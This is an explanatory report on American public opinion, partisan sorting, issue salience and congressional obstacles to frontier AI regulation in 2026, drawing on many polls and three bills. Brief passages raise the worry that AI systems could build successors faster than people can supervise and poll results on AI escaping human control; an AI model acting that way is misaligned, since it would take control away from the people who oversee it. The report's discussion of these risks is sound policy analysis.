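# Partisan polarization, public salience and the political will to regulate AI

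## What stands between public concern about AI and a law?

In surveys, majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters say they want the federal government to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). But by early December 2026, Congress had passed no major law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills, some to restrain the industry and some to help it grow.

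Political scientists have several explanations for why public concern doesn't always lead to a law. Voters may want a rule but choose candidates based on other issues, such as grocery prices. The few people who oppose a rule may care about it far more than the many who favor it. An issue the parties agree on can also become partisan.

### Opinion, political will and party

A person's position on an issue is the side she takes. Pollsters can easily measure positions by asking, for example, whether the government should test AI models before release. Respondents give up nothing by answering yes or no, and their answers don't show how much the issue matters to them. An issue's salience is how much it matters to a person, especially when she votes. A retired teacher who favors testing but picks candidates for their health care plans has a position on AI, but the issue has low salience for her.

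Intensity is how strongly a person holds a position and how much she will do about it. A teacher and an engineer may give the same answers to every question in a survey, but only the engineer phones his representative every week and gives money to a campaign group. A pollster who reports only positions counts them equally, but their representative hears only from the engineer and probably gives his views more weight.

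Political will is officeholders' readiness to give up votes, time and favor with donors to pass a measure and then enforce it. A senator who says something must be done about AI has given up nothing yet. She shows political will when she gives up a vote on another bill she wanted, or angers a company that funded her last campaign.

People often confuse polarization with partisan sorting. Polarization means that the two parties' positions on an issue move far apart. Partisan sorting means that people's views line up with their party, whether or not anyone's views become more extreme. Imagine a town of 100 voters, split evenly between the Elm and Oak parties, who each rate how strict AI rules should be on a scale from 0 to 10. At first, half of each party answers 5 and the other half answers 6, so both parties average 5.5. Some voters then change parties, until everyone who answered 5 is an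 Elm and everyone who answered 6 is an Oak. The town is now perfectly sorted, although nobody has changed their mind about AI and the parties are only one point apart. If the Elms later move to 1 and the Oaks to 9, the parties have polarized as well. The sorted town could have settled on 5.5, which is within half a point of what every voter wanted, but in the polarized town any rule is at least four points from what at least half the voters want.

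Affective polarization, by contrast, is dislike of the other party and its members, whatever they think about AI. It could be high in the town even at the start, when the parties agreed. It can also defeat a popular measure, because a voter who despises the other party may oppose a rule she would otherwise like once that party's leader proposes it.

### Which rules are in question

Much of the confusion about what voters want arises because "regulating AI" can mean many different things. The rules discussed here apply to frontier developers. Under pre-release testing, evaluators check a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, before the public can use it. Licensing goes further by barring a company from releasing a model until a regulator approves it, so the model stays off the market if the regulator does nothing. Under a power to block, a company can release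 a model unless the government intervenes to stop it.

Liability lets courts make a developer pay after its model does harm, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make the developer careful beforehand. Limits on the pace of development, the newest idea of the group, would restrict how fast models' capabilities may grow or how much AI research a company may hand over to AI systems. These limits respond to a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors faster than people can supervise.

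Many voters who tell pollsters they are worried about AI are thinking of the electricity and water that data centers use, chatbots that talk to children, or deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings of real people). Congress can act on any of these without regulating frontier developers. It did so on deepfakes with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

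Politicians and pollsters also group these concerns together. More than half of voters in the 2026 midterm elections called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Voters angry about a power line and voters afraid of losing control of AI could both have given that answer. After the election, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter in which the Colorado Democrat raises young people's first jobs, energy bills, farmers' water and the risk of a catastrophic incident in a single paragraph. Advocacy groups tend to keep the subjects separate. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding safety standards and independent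 testing of advanced models. In the letter, hosted by ARI (2026), they write that safety rules for children's chatbots also deserve attention, but they don't include them in the minimum they ask for.

### Federal rules in December 2026

Three proposals in Congress would bind frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would allow the government to block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how much they require companies to do before the government has to intervene.

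The FRONTIER (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting) Act requires the least. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version in July. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists its main requirements as risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored that version, has since revised it. Her version leaves the testing to independent organizations and, as Hashim and colleagues note, sets no binding federal safety standards. On November 19 she released a section-by-section summary and promised the full text later, according to a congressional press release redistributed by Targeted News Service.

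Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his release on Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which independent organizations evaluate each advanced model and the developer needs approval before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The most demanding proposal, the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence), is still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released its text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be held responsible for unintended actions their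 models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development, because the regulator could require companies to keep capability growth within stated bounds and maintain meaningful human oversight, which would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft also includes civil penalties and an emergency authority to stop models that pose an immediate danger (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most other provisions would take effect 18 months later. Even if the president signed the bill on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, companies would not face most of its duties until July 2028.

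None of the three would override, or preempt, stronger state laws. Until recently, a federal bill usually had to include preemption. The draft that led to FRONTIER would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In September, Senate negotiators were still working on preemption in another draft (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Preemption matters because some states have already acted. California passed a frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines the choices the state faces in carrying it out.

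At the federal level, the White House has relied on agreements with companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Participation is voluntary, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, followed on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

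Those are real commitments with dates, and they came faster than any statute could have. But Congress has set no penalty for breaking them, they do not bind developers that never signed, and a later president can let them lapse. Two weeks before the signing, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that only legislation could require every company to have them.

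### The route through Congress

To become law, a bill has to get through a committee, get time on the floor, pass both chambers in identical words and be signed by the president. Its opponents only have to stop it at one of these steps, and at each step a group much smaller than half of Congress can be enough.

Most bills die in committee without a vote. The chamber's leaders send each new bill to the committee responsible for its subject, and the chair decides whether to hold hearings or a vote. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful AI systems and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for refusing to comply. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which has fewer than thirty members, on September 29, 2025.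 Legisletter, a site that tracks bills, lists that referral as the bill's latest action. House members can force a bill out of committee with a petition, but they need 218 signatures, a majority of the House, and members of the majority party who sign are defying their own leaders.

A bill that clears committee needs floor time, which the majority party's leaders allocate. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September, though the House passed a bill on data centers' energy costs that same week. One of the eleven would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. By custom, Speakers also avoid votes on bills that most of their own party opposes. When the majority is narrow, little more than a quarter of the House can therefore block a bill that would pass if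 it came to a vote.

The Senate's majority leader has similar control. Hawley and Blumenthal had to press congressional leaders for a vote on one of their AI bills in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same power explains why Senator Hickenlooper's office addressed its letter to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader and asked for a plan on AI from day one. The challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, responded with a plan in which he promised to move bipartisan bills on independent evaluation and liability (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He lost the race on December 1.

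A bill also has to survive the Senate filibuster, which lets a minority block legislation by refusing to end debate. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to advance. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and will hold 56 Senate seats next year (Phillips, 2026, *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate*), so an AI bill with every Democrat behind it would still need four Republicans. Certain budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but Senate rules keep out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would very likely exclude a licensing system for AI models. The majority could change the 60-vote rule, but *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) finds the party divided over whether to try.

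Both chambers must then agree on the same text. The House could pass a bill that leaves state laws alone and the Senate could pass one that overrides them, without either becoming law. Any bill that has not passed expires when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors of all three frontier proposals will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress.

The last obstacle is the president's veto. Congress can override it only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so 34 senators or 146 members of the House are enough to uphold it. Independent Voter News (2026), in *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?*, points out that Trump's veto could keep even the most sweeping change to the filibuster from having any effect until 2029. Until then, an AI law needs either his consent or many Republican votes to override him.

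## How far do Republicans and Democrats agree about regulating AI?

Because the president can veto an AI law, Republican voters' views affect its chances more than a national average would suggest. In the main surveys of 2026, more than half of Republicans said they wanted more regulation than there is now, and the share of Democrats who said so was usually larger. The gap between the parties ranges from about 5 to 65 percentage points, depending on the question.

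### The main surveys of 2026

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of the parties. The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20. It asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Overall, 65% said "too little", including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. Only 8% said "too much". The figure for independents is rough, because only 162 took part and a later report on the same survey, the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts it at 61%. Both reports give the same figures for Democrats and Republicans.

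The center also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight; the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In each party, 22% thought Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. AI regulation was therefore less partisan than the other issues, but most people still answered along party lines when the pollster named two politicians.

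Support is much higher for particular safeguards. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, 86% favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were against it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose slowing down.

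That same week, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the parties differed on other aims, with Republicans keener on economic growth and competition with China and Democrats keener on limiting environmental harm.

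Two polls in October produced similar results, with majorities of both parties wanting more regulation of AI. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed registered voters over six days ending October 5. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the poll, says that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation, and that 62% of all voters feared AI could escape human control. A third of Republicans thought the Trump administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Navigator Research, a polling project aligned with Democrats, found that 66% of people wanted more regulation, including 74% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 61% of Republicans. Only 12% wanted less. Even among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation.

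### How solid the answers are

Some people say yes to almost anything a pollster proposes, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. It inflates measured support for any proposal and makes the parties look closer than they are. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans really favor a rule, and a fifth of the remaining people in each party say yes anyway. A poll would record 76% and 60%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 16.

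Pollsters can limit the bias by presenting both sides of a question equally. When they ask only whether people support or oppose a safeguard, close to nine in ten support it. Support was 86% in the Quinnipiac poll, and in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of 1,690 adults favored independent review before companies deploy their most powerful systems. When the options are "too little" and "too much", or "more" and "less", about two-thirds choose the stricter side. Some of this gap reflects a real difference between the questions, since a person can support safety standards and still think the government has done about enough. But two-thirds is the safer estimate of how many Americans want more regulation than they have.

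Agreement bias can't explain all the support for safeguards, though. In May, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether rules should put the public interest or innovation first, and they couldn't say yes to both. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80% chose the public interest and 19% chose innovation. A Republican polling firm and a Democratic one jointly ran the survey.

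Many people also answer questions they have rarely thought about. In August 2025 the Program for Public Consultation (2025), which briefs people on a subject before asking their opinion, found that 31% of respondents had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. By early 2026, 78% of Annenberg's respondents had heard at least a moderate amount, but a third could not say whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulation. People who lack a view on that question are unlikely to have formed one on licensing or preemption.

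Their broader attitudes are steadier. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people again in June and July. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for building data centers nearby, where 1 would mean a perfect match in relative position and 0 no relationship. The center did not publish a correlation for the question on regulation.

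Another worry is that groups with a stake in the answer pay for some of the polls. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, published the Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), in which Bullfinch asked whether AI could become dangerous and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. The next question on its list was whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and people who had just thought about weapons of mass destruction would find it hard to say no.

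Yet advocates don't consistently report higher support than other pollsters. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favors oversight of advanced AI, found 68% in favor of a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. That's well below what Quinnipiac and Verasight found for similar safeguards. The institute found more support for a more vivid proposal. In its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) covers a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September. Offered three choices, 71% of Republican voters wanted mandatory testing before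 release, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing. The wording of the question seems to affect these results more than the sponsor does, although sponsors can still choose which results to publish.

### What happens when a rule has a price

Support may shrink when people hear about a rule's drawbacks. When Quinnipiac mentioned slower development, 86% of respondents still said yes, but losing to a rival country is a more serious drawback than delay. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than half of Americans said slowing AI down would be good (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026), and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (Lange, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 2026).

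Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a September Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to put keeping America's lead first.

A Fox News poll from December 2025 seems to contradict this. Eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). But Fox mentioned China only as a reason to hurry and presented caution as a way to manage risks, whereas Politico raised the possibility that slowing down would leave the country behind. The difference in wording probably explains much of the difference in results, although the polls were also nine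 eventful months apart.

Most people don't see a conflict between AI safety and staying ahead of China until someone points it out. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Since the two figures add up to 150%, at least half the respondents must have said both. They can support a bill that requires testing without giving up either belief, provided the tests don't take long. But if a bill limits how fast AI capabilities grow, opponents can easily ask Politico's question, so its sponsors can't count on 86% support.

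The 63% who saw a real possibility of destruction did not necessarily think it likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June in which 27% called it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. The two results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance at one in ten may well call it a real possibility but not likely.

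### Where the parties differ

The parties are closest when pollsters ask about principles and safeguards. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said they put safety ahead of innovation. The parties differ more on who should regulate AI and whether the federal government has done enough. Several of the widest gaps appear in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,397 adults.

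| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 | Balara, May 2026 |
| Put safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 |
| Formal review of advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% | 12 | AI Policy Institute poll in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram |
| More regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 | Navigator Research, October 2026 |
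| Stricter government regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 | Reuters/Ipsos poll in 商傳媒, October 2026 |
| The people leading AI do not represent my interests | 54% | 35% | 19 | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 |
| Coordinate with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 | Balara, May 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow, September 2026 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 |
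| Limit the building of data centers | 69% | 43% | 26 | Reuters/Ipsos poll in 商傳媒, October 2026 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | 29 | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 |
| Oppose military use of AI to select targets | 72% | 27% | 45 | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 |

Republicans control the government in 2026, so asking whether it has done enough about AI is partly asking about Trump. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans but only 4% of Democrats approved of his handling of AI policy. Republicans who want strict testing may be more reluctant than Democrats to tell a pollster that the president has fallen short. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 18% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats gave no opinion on whether the government was doing enough. The usual gap reversed when Vanderbilt University asked in the spring about regulating AI. Axios' *Vanderbilt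 poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were in favor. One poll is weak evidence of a reversal, but it is consistent with the idea that part of the gap in other polls reflects who is in office.

International rules divide the parties for a related reason. In a March 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union (*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 2025). A testing requirement that Congress writes and an American agency enforces therefore starts with broader support than one that depends on a treaty.

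### Is the gap growing?

Pew found in June 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In September 2026, the AP-NORC poll found a 22-point gap between the parties on whether AI was developing too fast. Because people can be concerned about AI without thinking it is developing too fast, these polls don't show whether the parties moved apart in those fifteen months. That would require asking the same question more than once.

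Even then, small changes in the gap between the parties mean little. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 adults in August, including 324 Republicans and 357 Democrats, with margins of error of 5.6 points for Republicans and 5.3 for Democrats. The margin for the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 7.7 points. The change in that gap between two polls of this size has a margin of about 11 points, so an increase from 20 to 28 points could easily be chance.

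By that measure, the gap on regulation itself has barely changed. In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 83% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. By March 2026 the figures were 88% and 59%, which widened the gap from 26 points to 29. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the share answering "too little" rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, which narrowed the gap by two points. Navigator's total for more regulation has risen six points since December 2025, but its October report compares only the total, so it doesn't show whether the parties moved together.

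Opposition to data centers has grown in both parties. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the share opposed to new ones in their area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

Pew's surveys show Republicans becoming less concerned about AI and Democrats more so, a change too large to be chance. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%, in a survey of 5,023 people. Pew's headline described the parties as equally concerned, which was true that month, but the equality may have been temporary because the two parties were moving in opposite directions. Quinnipiac's polls give only weak evidence that these trends have continued. The share of Democrats who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives exceeded the Republican share by four points in April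 2025 and seven points in March 2026, but it rose in both parties.

The clearest sign of a growing partisan split is how people rate AI companies. Axios and the Harris Poll ask Americans each year to rate the reputations of 100 well-known firms. The Washington Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also gained favor among Republicans relative to Democrats. Anthropic, which had been in a public dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of its models, entered the ranking in 2026 with a one-point gap between the parties.

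Quinnipiac's results point the same way. In April 2025, 37% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said the people leading AI development did not represent their interests. Eleven months later, the figures were 54% and 35%. Republicans' distrust rose more slowly, so the gap grew from 8 points to 19. Chance could produce a change of about that size in polls as large as Ipsos's, so the result is suggestive on its own and more convincing alongside the Harris ratings. Voters might be taking sides on companies before they do so on rules partly because of what party leaders tell them.

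### Is the pattern American?

Many people outside the United States also want AI regulation to put safety first. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, each person saw pairs of invented proposals and picked one from each pair. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices. The method also avoids agreement bias, since nobody can say yes to both proposals.

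Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the difference made by either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. China showed a preference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favored safety most.

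Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's self-placement on a left–right scale made no difference to their support for regulation or to which proposals they preferred. This does not necessarily contradict the 20-point party gaps in American polls, because they estimated the effect across all seven countries together, and left–right placement is not the same as loyalty to an American party. Their result would fit a gap that comes more from the parties and the president than from beliefs about markets and the state, but it doesn't establish that this is the cause.

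Americans as a group showed no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules and the Chinese preferred national ones. The Fox News poll suggests that this is because Americans are divided by party. American voters split 51% to 49% on coordinating with other countries, with six in ten Democrats in favor and six in ten Republicans preferring to act alone.

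## How much does AI matter when Americans vote?

In July 2026, the Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss, and fewer than 4% named AI. In November, 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Concern may have grown in between, but much of the difference comes from how the pollsters asked. Which figure is closer to the truth matters to legislators, because they can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect how people vote.

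### How pollsters measure salience

Pew surveyed 3,554 adults, including 2,779 registered voters, for *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026). It used an open question, which people answer in their own words. Among the registered voters, 29% named an economic issue, and about half of those mentioned the cost of living. Government ethics came next at 9%, followed by immigration at 7% and health care at 5%. Pew listed only answers that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI was not among them.

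Open-ended survey questions show what comes to mind first. They can understate concern about a new issue like AI, because a voter whose second-biggest worry is AI counts the same as one who never thinks about it. Researchers also have to sort the answers into categories, so someone who fears losing her job to a chatbot may be counted under "economy".

Other pollsters give people a list of issues and ask them to choose the most important. The list may remind people of AI, but they still have to choose it over every other issue. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that when the polling firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October, 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15. OpenAI, which depends on data centers to run its models, paid for the survey. But NBC's October poll also found that 3% considered AI data centers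 the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

A share that small could still matter in a close race. Each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so if a third of the 3% switched in the same direction, the margin would move by two percentage points.

Far more people call AI important when they rate each issue separately, because they can call as many issues important as they like. An AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from October 8 to 12 found that 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The figures were 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war in Iran. These five figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent counted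 more than three of the five issues among the most important.

Ratings also depend on how strong the top answer sounds. In Gallup's October survey of registered voters, 30% called data-center construction "extremely important" to their vote for Congress, and 47% said the same about Iran. Iran's rating was 17 points higher in that month's AP-NORC poll, probably because Gallup's top answer sounded stronger. Comparing AI with other issues in the same poll is therefore safer than comparing its ratings across polls. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's ratings, and that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did.

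Most of these questions were about AI in general or data centers, but the AP-NORC poll also asked about legislation. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress. About the same share wanted Congress to prioritize investigating the Trump administration, and half as many wanted it to prioritize supporting the president's agenda. About eight in ten wanted it to prioritize lowering the cost of living, and seven in ten ending the war. This is the most direct evidence of how much weight voters give to AI laws, although it doesn't distinguish testing of frontier models from rules on chatbots or deepfakes.

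### What the Election Day surveys found

PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports on a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. About four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined. But when asked specifically about AI data centers, about one in four voters called them "crucial".

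NBC's result is closer to the AP's than it first appears. NBC's 56% combines 23% of voters who called AI and data centers a crucial factor with 33% who called them a major one, and the 23% nearly matches the AP's one in four. Far more of NBC's voters considered other issues crucial or major. Some 90% said so of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement.

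CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. American television networks have traditionally shared an exit poll, so the CBS and NBC figures may not be independent.

| Survey, 2026 | What people answered | AI or data centers | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
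| Pew, July | The one issue candidates should discuss, in their own words | AI: under 4% | Economy: 29% | Daniller and colleagues |
| TrueDot, October | The most important issue in their vote | Data centers: 3% | Not reported | Lundry |
| Gallup, October | Whether each issue was extremely important | Data-center construction: 30% | Iran: 47% | EconoTimes |
| AP-NORC, October | Whether each issue was among the most important | AI: 35% | Economy: 85% | EconoTimes |
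| AP-NORC, October | High priorities for the next Congress | New AI laws: about 40% | Cost of living: about 80% | Sanders and Catalini |
| AP Voter Poll, November | Whether the issue was crucial | AI data centers: about 25% | Not reported | Lundry |
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether the issue was a crucial or major factor | AI and data centers: 56% | Cost of living: 89% | Lundry |

People may also overstate an issue's influence when a pollster brings it up. TrueDot tested this by randomly splitting its sample in half. It asked one half how much weight they had given to the candidates' positions on data centers, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes. The gap was 24 points, and chance would rarely produce one larger than about four points between groups of that size.

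This is probably because asking "how much" implies that there was some influence. A voter who chose her candidate because of grocery prices, but who also dislikes data centers, may say that data centers partly influenced her vote. If NBC's voters exaggerated in the same proportion as TrueDot's, the 56% would shrink to about 32%. That estimate is rough because the two questions differ, but it is close to AP-NORC's 35% for AI. About a third of voters seem to have given AI or data centers real weight, and very few put them first.

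### What anger at data centers is about

People who oppose a data center may be afraid of the AI systems inside it, or they may not want a large industrial building nearby. In September, the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 1,000 people whether they would support a data center in their community and had them explain why in their own words. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% were opposed and 11% in favor. The researchers used AI to classify the explanations. Environmental damage or resource use came up in 28% of them, land use and local disruption in 15%, distrust of AI and its industry in 13%, and electricity bills and other costs in 10%. Jesse Rhodes, the poll's co-director, concluded that opposition to data centers isn't a proxy for a general fear of AI.

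In TrueDot's survey, electricity bills were voters' top worry about data centers, at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid at 15% each, and water use at 13%. The two surveys differ on how much bills matter, perhaps because one asked people to explain in their own words, but their figures for AI are similar, at 13% and 15%. Even those figures probably overstate fear of losing control of AI, since "AI harms" could also include lost jobs and deepfakes.

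Opposition to data centers is also higher when they are closer to home. Lundry reports that in a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers across the country, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. If people mainly feared what AI systems might do, distance would matter much less, because a dangerous model could harm them just as easily wherever it was trained.

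Local ballots showed the same tendency. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 47 measures on data centers, and supporters of restrictions won 46 of them. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents overturned the rezoning of about 546 acres with roughly 80% of the vote, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Support for restrictions averaged 76% where the ballot mentioned data centers and 64% where it did not. The measures came from different towns and proposed different rules, so the 12-point difference may not be due to wording. But votes on particular projects, or on whether a community wanted data centers at all, tended to be more lopsided than votes on planning procedures.

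Still, more than about 15% of the voters in NBC's 56% may have been thinking about AI itself. Some of those voters may worry about AI but have no data center planned nearby. Distrust of the technology may also make people less willing to put up with noise or higher bills, even if they never mention that distrust. Opposition also has a broader environmental side. Americans became more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the year to September, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

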